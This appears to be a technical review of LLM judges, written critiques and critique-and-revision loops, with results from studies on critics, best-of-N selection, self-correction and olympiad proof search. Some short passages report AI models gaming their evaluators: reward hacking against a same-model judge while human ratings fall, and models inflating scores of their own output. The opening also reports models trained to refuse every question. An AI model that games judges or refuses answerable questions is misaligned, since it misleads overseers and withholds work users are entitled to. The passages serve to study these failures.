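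That suggested a grader with no outside knowledge. Before training, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question from the model itself. If at least 20 agreed, that answer was treated as correct, and otherwise only "I don't know" earned a reward. On average over both models and three sets of questions, results with this vote were within 0.2 points of those with the true reward from the answer key. The result was 3.4 points lower for Qwen on TriviaQA, where the model was often confidently wrong. A stricter cutoff fixed this, but choosing the cutoff requires some labelled answers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 still did better than the vote by an average of 2.0 points, and the judge with references did better by an average of 3.1.

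Grading against correct answers also produced false rejections. On another dataset, NQ-open, text matching against the answer key rejected 37% to 39% of right answers because their wording differed from the reference. Four of the six Qwen models trained with this matching ended up saying "I don't know" to every question.

Before training a model with a judge, a developer can use the judge to score answers that the model gives consistently, then count the rejections by type of question. The model may learn to refuse the types of question whose answers the judge mostly rejects. The evidence comes from small models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, answering short factual questions. Yue and Vance didn't test longer, open-ended answers. In one attempt with a different refusal task, the judges' rejections didn't cluster by category, so it isn't clear how common such clusters are elsewhere.

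## What a written critique adds to a verdict

A written critique can identify where an error is and suggest how to fix it, in addition to giving a verdict. A critic can be right about one of these and wrong about another.

Take a short problem. A shop takes 25% off an $80 coat, then adds 10% sales tax to the reduced price. The reduced price is $60 and the tax is $6, so the customer pays $66. Suppose a model correctly works out the $60, but then takes 10% of the original $80, adds $8 and answers $68. Four critics might respond like this:

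| Critique | Verdict | Location | Advice | Answer if the model follows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wrong." | Right | None | None | Unknown |
| "Wrong. The discount is $25, so the reduced price is $55." | Right | Wrong | Wrong | $63 |
| "Wrong. The error is in the tax. Subtract the $8." | Right | Right | Wrong | $52 |
| "Wrong. The tax should be 10% of $60." | Right | Right | Right | $66 |

All four critics would get full marks on a test that counts only verdicts, even though the second would make the model rewrite a correct step.

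Poor critiques with correct verdicts are common. In *RealCritic*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) had people read critiques from CriticBench, an earlier benchmark that counts a critique as good whenever its verdict is correct. The verdict was correct for 81.3% of the critiques, but almost a third of those critiques were poor. The paper's text states that CriticBench counts about 30% of poor critiques as good, but the paper's own figures put that share at 86%, because 30.1% of all the critiques were poor and 26.0% were poor with a correct verdict. In this sample, a correct verdict did not indicate a better critique, since 68% of critiques with correct verdicts were good, compared with 78% of those with wrong verdicts.

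### Comparing a critique with a human's

One way to measure a critique is to check whether it makes the points a person would make. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this measure to train a generative reward model that compares two answers. Rewarding only the model's verdicts would reinforce bad reasoning whenever it picked the right answer by luck.

During training, one helper model lists the points that a good critique of the two answers should cover. Another labels each point as matched, missing or incorrect. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with each label, the critique's score is:

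Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that matches three of five points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. If it had left out the point it got wrong, it would have scored 6/8, or 0.75, so a mistake lowers the score more than an omission does. The reward model receives a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict, and 1 plus a bonus based on this score for a right one.

Human critiques are expensive, so the helper models first learned from 12,000 pairs of answers that had critiques. Training then extended to 48,000 pairs with only a preference label. When every attempt at a pair picked the wrong answer, the reward model could revise one attempt using feedback on the points that attempt had missed or misstated. The feedback did not reveal which answer people preferred.

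Li and colleagues report that their method is more accurate than competing training methods on seven benchmarks. Those benchmarks test verdicts, so the gains don't show that the critiques would help a model revise its answer. The score also covers only what is on the list, so a critic could identify the tax error in the coat problem, add a false complaint about the discount and still get full marks.

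### Checking whether the revised answer improves

*RealCritic* measures critiques by the share of the resulting corrected solutions that are right. The critic reads a question and a solution, writes a critique, and then writes a corrected solution. The questions come from five mathematics datasets and three multiple-choice ones. About half of the solutions that the critics received from other models were already correct, so a critic that changed nothing would score about 50% on them.

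| Critic | Solving directly (%) | Correcting its own solution (%) | Correcting other models' solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | 65.6 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | 58.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | 57.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | 55.1 |

All six critics improved the other models' solutions on average, but four of them would have done better by answering the questions directly. Five also made their own solutions worse when they critiqued them. The exception was OpenAI's o1-mini, the only reasoning model in the test. Its gain may be partly an artefact, because it got only 20% of one set of college mathematics questions right when solving them directly, about half what most of the others managed. That looks more like a problem with the format of its answers than with its mathematics.

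The critics' results varied widely by subject, which the averages don't show. On the easier datasets, such as GSM8K, about 50 of every 100 solutions were wrong, and the critics repaired 30 to 45 of them. On specialised science questions, they often turned correct solutions into wrong ones, and GPT-4o's score on one such set fell to 37%.

This measure is closer to what a developer wants from a critique, but it doesn't isolate the critique's effect. The critic also writes the correction, so a strong model could write a useless critique and then solve the problem from scratch. Tang and colleagues adjusted their prompt and checked the outputs to discourage this. A stricter test would have a different model revise the answer using the critique.

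### Training a critic on the revisions it leads to

Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, use that stricter arrangement to train critics. Their method, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), works in four steps:

1. A model writes an answer, and the critic writes four different critiques of it.
2. The first model revises its answer five times for each critique.
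3. An LLM judge compares every revision with the original answer, in both orders. A revision gets 1 if the judge prefers it, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the original. The average is the critique's utility.
4. Training makes critiques with high utility more likely.

The target for the last step is a new probability for each critique c:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(utility(c) / β)

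Here β controls how far the critic can move from its starting point. With β at 0.2, training would multiply the likelihood of a critique with a utility of 0.9, relative to one with a utility of 0.5, by about 7.4. This only requires judging whether the answers improved, so nobody has to rate the critiques themselves.

The next table shows results for Llama-3-8B as the critic, averaged over five models that wrote and revised the answers. A utility of 50 means the revisions were no better than the originals. The last three columns give the answers' accuracy on two mathematics tests and on GPQA's science questions.

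| Critic | Utility | MATH (%) | GSM8K (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | – | 17.1 | 42.1 | 27.7 |
| None (the model revises unaided) | 72.6 | 22.9 | 54.4 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, untrained as a critic | 75.8 | 25.4 | 58.1 | 25.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained on preferred critiques | 72.9 | 21.9 | 60.8 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, trained with RCO | 84.3 | 32.3 | 71.0 | 30.1 |
| Llama-3-70B, untrained as a critic | 82.2 | 36.9 | 76.1 | 30.3 |

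The second row is the fairest baseline, because a second attempt alone can improve a model's answer. Against that baseline, the RCO critic added 17 points on GSM8K and 9 on MATH but almost nothing on GPQA, where the untrained critic made answers worse. The utility scores come from an LLM judge and could reflect its biases, but the mathematics results are graded against known answers. Some of the gain may come from the critic solving the problem and including its solution in the critique, since the critic, Llama-3-8B, is better at mathematics than the older Llama 2 models whose answers it critiqued.

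The fourth row of the table comes from a critic trained on pairs of critiques, with an LLM choosing the better of each pair. Yu and colleagues also had people compare critiques of 200 answers, and people preferred this critic's critiques to the RCO critic's 29.5% of the time, compared with 17.0% for the untrained critic's. But people preferred the answers revised using its critiques about as often (27.0%) as those revised using the untrained critic's (26.5%). It had learned to write critiques that read well, with more thorough analysis but vaguer suggestions.

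### A bare "wrong" against a reasoned critique

In *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared critiques containing different amounts of information. They took models that had finished reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, sampled four answers to each of 4,000 training questions, and kept the questions on which all four answers were wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B, that was 29% of the questions.

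The model then revised each wrong answer after one of three critiques. The first was one sentence stating that the solution was incorrect. The second added the correct final answer. The third was a step-by-step critique written by GPT-4o.

The repair rates have different denominators. The paper reports that 36.47% of Qwen2.5-7B's refinements with the reasoned critique were valid, but this counts only wrong answers that received a usable critique. GPT-4o produced a usable critique for only 60.06% of wrong answers, so Qwen2.5-7B repaired about 22% of all its wrong answers. The short critiques were always usable, so their rates need no adjustment. The table gives the adjusted rates and, in brackets, the share of questions on which the model repaired at least one of its four answers.

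| Model | "Wrong" (%) | "Wrong", with the answer (%) | Reasoned critique (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.1 (7.1) | 2.0 (6.9) | 21.9 (55.4) |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 3.6 (11.2) | 3.9 (12.2) | 29.5 (67.0) |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 3.3 (8.7) | 3.7 (10.7) | 5.3 (20.0) |

Even after the adjustment, the reasoned critique led Qwen2.5-7B to correct about ten times as many answers as a bare "wrong" did. The advantage was much smaller for the reasoning model, which had initially failed on under 4% of the questions. Those questions were presumably very hard, and GPT-4o may not have been able to solve them either.

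Surprisingly, giving the model the correct answer made no difference, even though it could have copied the answer and passed the check. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that an answer without an explanation gives a model little guidance. But the test can't separate the value of locating an error from the value of advice. The GPT-4o critique they print as an example identifies the faulty steps, outlines the correct method and ends with the correct answer, so it is partly a worked solution. The test also has no group in which the model tried again without feedback, so the 2% success rate after a bare "wrong" may be just what a fifth attempt would achieve anyway.

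The researchers then built critiques into training with Critique-GRPO, a method in which the model learns from both its first answers and its revised ones. Average accuracy on eight tests was 42.7% with the better of two ordinary reinforcement learning methods. With Critique-GRPO, it was 44.6% when the critique was just "wrong", 45.3% when it included the correct answer, and 47.1% when GPT-4o wrote it. Accuracy fell to 46.0% when the critiques grew from about 700 tokens to 2,100.

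A good critique gives the model something new to learn from, but most of the gain depended on how the training used it. Adding one randomly chosen revision to the training data raised accuracy by only 0.6 points. Favouring correct revisions added 0.7, and giving extra weight to unfamiliar steps in the revised answers added 3.1.

### Revising against selecting

None of these tests compares revision with best-of-N selection, the obvious alternative. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, using JETTS, a benchmark that covers mathematics, code and instruction following. In the selection task, a judge chose from ten answers by the same model. In the revision task, the model revised one answer for up to nine rounds using the judge's critiques. The judge then chose from the original and its revisions, up to ten answers in all, the same maximum as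 in the selection task.

The judge's result is the lower of two ratios. The first is the score after revision divided by the score after selection, and the second is the score after revision divided by the score of a single answer. If single answers score 60%, selection reaches 66% and revision reaches 63%, the ratios are 0.95 and 1.05, so the result is 0.95.

The six judges that could write critiques had results from 0.941 to 0.996. These figures mean that revision failed to beat both alternatives at once, not that it usually made answers worse than the first attempt. On every dataset, at least one of the alternatives did about as well or better. The models often stopped after a few revisions. Llama 3.1 8B revised the most, but the judge's final choice was most often its original answer. The researchers read more than 100 of the revisions and found that judges praised wrong answers for being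 easy to follow and criticized the style of correct ones, which sometimes led the model to change a right answer to a wrong one.

When selecting among ten answers, the best judge, with 70 billion parameters, achieved only 18% of the possible improvement over a single answer, and no 8-billion-parameter judge achieved more than 4%. On two mathematics datasets, no judge reliably beat a majority vote among the ten answers.

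*CompassJudger-2* (2025) also found that weak critiques often lowered the scores of revised answers. The judges in JETTS date from 2024, and most were trained to grade rather than to give useful advice, so the JETTS results are weaker evidence about current models or about critics trained with a method like RCO.

*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, is more favourable to revision. It used open-ended medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers, two larger models served as judges, and gpt-oss-120b graded the results against the rubrics on what is effectively a 100-point scale.

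With best-of-N, the average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points with four samples to 17.2 with 40. One round of revision improved the average score by 1.1 to 22.8 points in all eight combinations of writer, judge and subject. Feedback from Qwen3-30B as the judge led to larger gains than feedback from gpt-oss-20b in every comparison.

Selection had an advantage in this study because the judge that chose among the samples had the grader's rubric. For revision, the judge used the rubric only to pick one to three general hints, such as "cover all parts of the question". It then wrote its feedback without the rubric, and the writer never had the rubric either. A single revision could still gain more than 20 points, which suggests that critiques can work very well on this kind of task. But the final scores come from one LLM grader, and a revised answer may gain points by covering more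 of the rubric without becoming more accurate.

Differences in task and judge size help explain why the two studies seem to contradict each other. If a long medical answer is mostly right but lacks two important warnings, a critic can point them out and the writer can add them. A mathematics answer is right or wrong, and a critic that can't solve the problem can offer little help. The judges in the later study were also much larger than the models they advised, whereas many of the judges in JETTS were smaller.

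### Using the judge earlier, or only for its score

A judge can also guide an answer while the model is still writing it. In beam search, the model writes several possible next lines, the judge scores the partial answers, and the model continues only the highest-scoring ones. Zhang and colleagues found that this raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's medical score from 26.4 to as much as 52.3 with 20 continuations at each step. But Llama-3.1-8B's science score never exceeded 54.8, slightly below the 55.1 it got by answering directly. In JETTS, a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained to score individual steps guided beam search better than any of the LLM judges, including those ten times its size.

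When a judge's verdicts serve only as training rewards, the model being trained never receives the critique, so the critique can help only by improving the verdict. To test this, Zhang and colleagues had judges write a critique before the verdict, after it, or not at all. Writing it afterwards produced the best model, or tied for best, in 12 of 16 comparisons.

With Qwen2.5-3B as the judge, one model's science score was 30.2 when the critique came before the verdict, 34.0 with no critique and 34.6 when the critique came after. A language model writes from left to right, so a critique written after the verdict can't have changed it, and the 0.6-point gain over no critique must come from the wording of the prompt or from chance. It is more believable that writing the critique first can make a weak judge's verdicts worse. With the stronger gpt-oss-20b, the order made almost no difference.

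When the judge rated each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true or false, training produced better models in 10 of 16 comparisons, even though the finer scale made gpt-oss-20b's verdicts less accurate. The training method learns from differences in score between answers to the same question, and finer scores produce fewer ties.

### When a critique is worth its cost

A critique is most useful when the model almost never gives a right answer, because there is then rarely a right answer to select. Suppose a fresh attempt at a hard question succeeds 2% of the time, roughly the success rate in the Critique-GRPO test when the model was told only that its answer was wrong. A developer would need about 12 attempts for a 22% chance of at least one right answer, plus a judge that could recognise it. For Qwen2.5-7B, one critique from GPT-4o and one revision were about as successful. The comparison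 is rough because real questions vary in difficulty, but it shows why using a knowledgeable critic can be more efficient than drawing more samples.

If the model is right on a fair share of its attempts, sampling more answers is usually a better use of computation than critique and revision. Samples can run in parallel, while a revision has to wait for the critique. For questions with short answers, a majority vote is a good first choice because it adds little computation. If an imperfect judge picks the answer, too many samples lead to over-optimisation, but a handful is usually safe.

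Revision can also make correct answers wrong. If 80% of first answers are right and revision spoils 5% of those, it loses four answers in every 100. To break even, it has to repair four of the 20 wrong answers, or 20%, and GPT-4o's critiques achieved about that rate for Qwen2.5-7B. A developer can reduce the risk by revising only the answers that the critic rejects. The critic's false-reject rate then caps the share of correct answers that revision can spoil.

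## Repeated critique and revision

Most critique loops are variations on this procedure, which repeats until a stopping rule ends it:

1. The model answers the question.
2. The judge grades the answer. If the verdict satisfies the stopping rule, or no rounds are left, go to step 5.
3. The judge writes a critique.
4. The model revises the answer using the critique. Go back to step 2.
5. The judge chooses which version to return.

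The judge decides whether to stop the loop, supplies feedback and chooses which version to keep. A judge that detects errors but explains them badly may still stop the loop at the right time, though only after many rounds. Many loops skip choosing a version (step 5) and return the latest one, even if an earlier one was better.

*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model to criticise an answer, rewrite it and compare the two versions. If the model picks the new version, it starts another round with that version. Otherwise it keeps the old one and stops. The limit is ten rounds, but the average in one test was 3.4.

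### The long-run share of correct answers

Let a be the chance that a round turns a wrong answer into a right one, and b the chance that it turns a right answer into a wrong one. If s is the share of answers that are right before a round, then afterwards:

new share = s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a

The share stops changing when the loop spoils as many answers as it repairs, which means that sb = (1 − s)a. Solving for s gives:

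long-run share = a / (a + b)

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning*, derive this result, as do Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. *MarkovScale* (2026) uses the same model, in which an answer is either right or wrong and nothing else about it matters. The starting share doesn't appear in the formula, so a model that starts below the long-run share will rise to it and a model that starts above will fall to it. The starting share does affect the results along the way. Writing L for the long-run share:

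share after t rounds = L − (1 − a − b)^t × (L − starting share)

A judge affects a and b by deciding which answers the model revises. If revision happens only after a rejection, then:

a = (1 − false-accept rate) × chance that a revision repairs a wrong answer

b = false-reject rate × chance that a revision spoils a right answer

Suppose 40% of first answers are right, and a revision corrects 25% of wrong answers but makes 30% of right ones wrong. The table compares two judges against a loop that revises every answer in every round. Both judges regrade every answer in each round, including those they have already accepted.

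| Judge | a | b | Right after 5 rounds (%) | After 10 rounds (%) | Long run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.30 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Accepts 30% of wrong answers, rejects 10% of right ones | 0.175 | 0.03 | 71 | 81 | 85 |
| Accepts no wrong answers, rejects 2% of right ones | 0.25 | 0.006 | 85 | 95 | 98 |

Even the more lenient judge nearly doubles the long-run share of right answers. It does so because it makes revision a tenth as likely to spoil a right answer, even though it also makes revision less likely to fix a wrong one.

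The formula assumes that all questions are alike. Suppose instead that there are equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and that revision repairs half of the wrong answers to the easy ones and none of the wrong answers to the hard ones. The average repair rate is still 25%, but with the lenient judge, 92% of the easy questions and none of the hard ones end up with right answers, so the overall share is 46% instead of 85%. The formula also assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round, which is false if a judge keeps making the same mistake about the same answer.

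Yang and colleagues tested the formula on eight models and eight datasets, asking each model the same question again for five rounds. They measured the two chances in a single round and used them to predict the other rounds' results, which were close to the actual ones. The test supports the formula only for simple self-correction, because it involved no outside critic, and only for models from 2024 or earlier.

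### Stopping rules

Many loops stop as soon as the judge accepts an answer, which makes a false accept permanent. If the lenient judge in the example used this rule, 61% of the final answers would be right instead of 85%. The strict judge would do better with the rule than without it, because it never accepts a wrong answer. Given enough rounds, every final answer would be right.

One precaution is to require several acceptances in a row. Huang and Yang used this rule in a 2025 system that solved five of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems. According to Liu and colleagues, the system accepts a proof after five consecutive passes and gives up after ten consecutive failures.

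If the verdicts were independent, a judge that accepts 30% of wrong answers would pass one five times in a row only 0.2% of the time. But a model that misses an error once is likely to miss it again, so the real figure would be higher. The rule also does little to correct for a very overconfident judge. Even with independent verdicts, a judge that accepts 90% of wrong answers would pass one five times in a row 59% of the time. Liu and colleagues prove that if this chance is at least as high as the chance of repair, an answer that starts out wrong ends up right at most half the time.

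They therefore tried a loop whose stopping point doesn't depend on the verdict. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model criticised and revised its answer for 80 rounds in each of 64 separate runs. The final answer was chosen by majority vote over the answers from the last ten rounds of all the runs. A vote can pick the right answer even when fewer than half of the answers are right, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another.

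The test used 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The model had failed on nine of them even with a majority vote over 128 attempts. The long loop solved five of the nine, while a loop with Huang and Yang's stopping rules solved two, mostly because it gave up too early. Over all the problems, the average accuracy of a single run rose from 82.8% to 89.3% on the 2024 competition and from 74.4% to 83.4% on the 2025 one.

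However, the long loop needed more than 10,000 model calls per problem, compared with 128 for the vote, and a single run on one of the hard problems used about 10 million tokens. The test therefore doesn't show that revision beats sampling when both use the same amount of compute. The best evidence for revision is a problem that the model never got right in 128 attempts but solved with the loop.

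*Refine-n-Judge* stops revising when the judge prefers the old version. This tests for improvement instead of correctness, so the loop can stop at a well-written wrong answer. The two versions may also be very similar, and the SAGE results showed that judges are often inconsistent in such cases. Stopping still seems to help, because GPT-4 preferred the loop's answers to those from a loop without a judge 74% of the time. Without the judge, answers tended to get longer with each revision.

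Other results for *Refine-n-Judge* depend heavily on the grading method. GPT-4 preferred the loop's answers to the best of ten separate answers by the same model 98.4% of the time. In a task with a checkable result, finding the right acronym for a title, the loop was right 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.8% for a single fresh answer. The loop started from deliberately wrong acronyms, so this is a real improvement, but far smaller than GPT-4's preference would suggest. The loop's instructions asked for qualities such as clarity and completeness, which GPT-4 may have rewarded even when the content was no more accurate.

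### How a gold reference can leak the answer

A gold-reference judge can make a critique loop look much more capable than it is. Suppose a model guesses at random on a four-option question and picks A. The judge checks the reference and returns "wrong", so the model tries B, then C. After three rejections, only D is left. On average, the model's accuracy would be 25% at first, 50% after one revision, 75% after two and 100% after three. Even if it ruled out only its latest answer each time, it would reach 78% after three revisions.

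The formula leads to the same conclusion, because a judge that always recognises a right answer never lets the loop replace one with a wrong answer. This makes b zero, so the long-run share of right answers is 100% for any repair rate above zero. Yang and colleagues confirmed this by adding a perfect verifier to their loop. Accuracy rose quickly towards 100%, though we can learn very little about the model's own ability from that figure.

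Telling a model only that its answer is wrong reveals less when there are many possible answers. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so each rejection rules out only one in a thousand. A written critique can reveal much more. In the coat problem from the previous section, telling the model that the tax should be 10% of $60 almost gives it the answer of $66.

Using a reference in the loop is reasonable if the same check will be available in practice, as when a programmer already has tests that the code must pass. Benchmark designers can prevent leakage by using the reference only after the loop has finished. If the loop needs the reference, a fairer comparison is with best-of-N using the same reference and number of attempts.

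### Early claims about self-correction

Interest in these loops grew in 2023, when Madaan, Tandon and colleagues introduced *Self-Refine*. In their method, one model writes an answer, criticises it and revises it, without extra training or outside feedback. In *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025), Javaji, Gauri and Zhu put the reported gains at 5 to 40 percentage points, depending on the task. The gains were smallest in mathematics, because the model seldom detected its own mistakes.

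*Learning from Mistakes via Cooperative Study Assistant for Large Language Models* (2023) found that results with Self-Refine got worse after two rounds. The model was poor at judging whether an answer was right, so it kept changing correct ones. Weaker models also struggled to write useful feedback. In one example, the question was whom "him" refers to in a sentence about a designer asking a janitor to clean a room. When prompted to explain why "the designer" was wrong, the model wrote only "The designer asked him to clean the room."

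Huang, Chen and colleagues gave a more general explanation the same year in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. Some earlier studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so right answers were never changed and accuracy couldn't fall. When Huang, Chen and colleagues removed that information, the models' accuracy on reasoning questions tended to fall. Their result doesn't rule out useful self-correction in writing, where a model may be able to notice an awkward sentence or a missing point without knowing a correct answer.

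*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that a model's own scores are also a poor guide to progress. Models tended to overrate their own output, and this bias grew as they revised it. The revisions made the text more fluent, but the models' scores rose by more than the quality did. Accurate feedback from outside the model reduced the bias.

In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues had a language model edit essays using scores and feedback from a judge based on the same model. The judge's scores kept rising while human ratings levelled off or fell. This is over-optimisation without training, since only the text changes. The problem was worse when the writer and the judge saw the same conversation history. A developer can reduce the risk by giving the judge only the question and the current answer, or by using a different model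 as the judge.

### What happens over many rounds

Even with good feedback, a model may not correct all its mistakes. In *Feedback Friction*, published in 2025, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had a model answer questions, then gave it specific feedback from another model that had access to the correct answers. The first model could try again up to ten times. Its accuracy rose at first but levelled off below what the researchers expected from a model that made full use of the feedback. Increasing the randomness of the answers and telling the model not to repeat earlier mistakes helped, but didn't close the gap. One would expect this result if some questions have a repair rate near zero, whoever writes the critique.

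Javaji and colleagues studied loops with no judge. They ran four models for 12 turns on 50 tasks each in scientific ideas, coding and mathematics. After the first turn, a model saw only its previous output and a short instruction, such as "improve it" or a request for more detail.

Repeated revision quickly made code worse. When told to make the code faster, Claude Sonnet 4 passed the tests on 90% of tasks in the first turn, but its pass rate fell sharply within a few turns. With vague instructions, its programs grew to more than 40 times their original length. The design probably exaggerates the decline, because the model could no longer see the original task and so couldn't check the code against it. The result is still a good reason to keep the task in every prompt and to stop once the tests pass.

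Repeated revision improved accuracy in mathematics, especially when the instruction was to explain each step in more detail. Averaged over all the instructions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 6.9% in the first turn to 40.5% in the twelfth. With the request for more detail, it rose to about 82%. Asking for a different method was much less effective.

The 82% figure is hard to believe for a small model on olympiad-level problems that it could no longer see. A Gemini model graded all 12 turns together by comparing them with the reference solution, and it may have given too much credit to long explanations. The same grader gave Llama's reasoning an average score of only 3.7 out of 10 in the last turn. The increase from 6.9% may overstate how many solutions were correct.

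A loop can also improve one aspect of an answer while making another worse. In *Multi-Agent LLMs for Generating Research Limitations* (Al Azher, Guo and Alhoori, 2026), several agents listed the weaknesses of scientific papers. A judge scored each list and returned any list below 8 out of 10 to its agent with feedback. The researchers compared the final lists with weaknesses that the papers' authors and reviewers had mentioned.

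With Llama 3 8B, feedback raised precision, the share of listed weaknesses that matched the reference, from 36.6% to 44.8%. But recall, the share of reference weaknesses that were listed, fell from 66.5% to 53.8%. F1, the usual combined measure, hardly changed, going from about 0.47 to 0.49. Al Azher and colleagues think the feedback led the model to polish its existing points instead of looking for new ones. For a tool meant to find overlooked problems, the loss of recall probably matters more than the gain in precision. The precision figure is also uncertain, because a weakness can be real even if no author or reviewer mentioned it.

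GPT-4o mini responded better to one round of feedback, which improved nearly all its quality scores. A second round lowered the scores of three of the four agents. The fourth, which extracted weaknesses the authors had already stated, improved in both rounds. GPT-4o mini was also the judge, so these scores may be biased toward its own style.

*Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin et al., 2026) tracked repaired and spoiled answers more directly. A model wrote eight solutions to a mathematics problem and revised each one separately for four rounds. The final answer was a majority vote over the eight revised solutions. A recovery is a change in the vote from wrong to right after a round, and a regression is a change from right to wrong. The change in accuracy is the recovery rate minus the regression rate.

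Recoveries outnumbered regressions overall, but revisions of individual solutions were much less reliable. For some models and rounds, they introduced more wrong answers than they corrected. In one geometry problem with a correct answer of 28°, a solution that had been right in the second and third rounds ended with 112°, and the critique missed the error. Five of the other seven solutions still gave 28°, so the final vote was correct.

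The table shows accuracy in per cent on two sets of mathematics problems. Reference answers played no part in the loop.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: OlympiadBench | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: MATH500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B: OlympiadBench | Qwen2.5-1.5B: MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 35.0 | 75.0 | 7.5 | 26.2 |
| Vote among eight answers | 39.5 | 79.0 | 12.5 | 29.4 |
| Reward model's choice from eight | 41.0 | 81.0 | 13.5 | 29.6 |
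| Revision without critiques, then vote | 44.9 | 80.4 | 23.0 | 55.6 |
| Revision with critiques, then vote | 47.2 | 81.6 | 24.5 | 58.0 |

Written critiques added only 1.2 to 2.4 points. Most of the improvement over the simple vote came from having the model continue and rewrite its solutions. The smaller model improved so much on MATH500 that part of the gain may come from finishing answers or formatting them correctly, rather than from better mathematics.

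The comparison also favours revision because the full method makes 104 model calls per question, while the simple vote makes eight. Bilal and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a vote with the same total computation. More rounds didn't always help. On a set of 40 competition problems, the smaller model scored 32.5% with eight solutions and four rounds, but 27.5% with five rounds.

### Loops that write proofs

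Critique loops suit mathematical proofs because a proof can be nearly right and fail at a single step. Proofs are also hard to judge, since a correct final answer doesn't make the argument valid. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a system from three versions of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra: the general model, one trained on worked examples and one trained by reinforcement learning. The system writes proofs in ordinary language and has no software to check them.

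In the first round, the three models write a total of 384 proofs of each problem. Each of the two specially trained models then judges every proof eight times, without a reference. If a proof gets full marks in all 16 verdicts, the search stops at the end of that round. Otherwise, the system picks up to 16 of the best proofs and gives the models up to eight critiques of each. The models write 192 revised proofs, which join the earlier ones in a pool. The search lasts at most eight rounds.

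The team tested the system on 30 olympiad-level problems. The table shows how many problems had an accepted proof by the end of each round, and the total score, out of 210, that a separate jury of three LLMs gave those proofs.

| Round | Reinforcement-learning model alone: accepted | Reinforcement-learning model alone: score | All three models: accepted | All three models: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
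| 1 | 7 | 47 | 13 | 91 |
| 2 | 12 | 82 | 23 | 160 |
| 3 | 16 | 109 | 24 | 167 |
| 4 | 20 | 137 | 24 | 167 |
| 5 | 20 | 137 | 24 | 167 |
| 6 | 22 | 151 | 25 | 167 |
| 8 | 23 | 152 | 25 | 167 |

Revision helped a lot in the early rounds. For the reinforcement-learning model alone, one round of 128 revisions produced accepted proofs for five more problems. In a separate test, writing another 128 proofs from scratch added only one. The two tests used different acceptance rules, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that revising promising proofs works better than starting again on problems this hard.

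The full system made nearly all its progress by the third round. In the sixth round, it accepted a proof for one more problem, but the jury gave that proof zero points. An explicit counterexample showed that the proof's conclusion was false. This is only one case, but late acceptances deserve extra suspicion because good proofs are rare for the problems that remain.

Moshkov and colleagues also compared acceptance rules on 300 proofs from the test, counting a proof as correct if the jury gave it full marks. They deliberately included many difficult cases, so the rates are useful for comparing the rules but don't apply to proofs in general.

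| Judges | Full marks needed | False-accept rate (%) | False-reject rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 8 of 8 | 31.6 | 22.8 |
| Reinforcement-learning model | 8 of 8 | 12.4 | 64.2 |
| Model trained on examples | 8 of 8 | 4.5 | 69.1 |
| Both trained models | 12 of 16 | 25.4 | 30.9 |
| Both trained models | 14 of 16 | 17.0 | 59.4 |
| Both trained models | 16 of 16 | 1.1 | 81.3 |

The system uses the last rule, which rejects four out of five correct proofs. That is too strict for most purposes, but here a false reject usually only delays the search, because the proof stays in the pool and can still be revised, or submitted if the search ends without an acceptance. A false accept is worse because it ends the search, and each round produces hundreds of proofs that could be wrongly accepted.

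The earlier example shows how much the stopping rule matters. With the same repair and spoiling rates, and a judge that accepts 1.1% of wrong answers and rejects 81.3% of right ones, the share of right answers would settle at 50% if the loop ran forever and kept only the latest version. If the loop stopped at the first acceptance, 92% of the final answers would be right.

Keeping every version also lets the system submit a proof when none has been accepted. This happened on five test problems, and submitting the highest-ranked proof in the pool for each raised the total score from 167 to 188.

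The system took part in the 2026 IMO and scored 30 out of 42, one point above the gold-medal threshold. It got full marks on four problems, and only one of those proofs needed revision. The system's own judges had estimated about 32 points, and the LLM jury gave nearly the same estimate when it graded the proofs afterwards. Both gave too much credit on the two problems that were hardest for the system, where the official graders awarded one point each. Agreement between the system's judges and the jury is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because both can make the same mistakes. This also applies to the error rates in the table.

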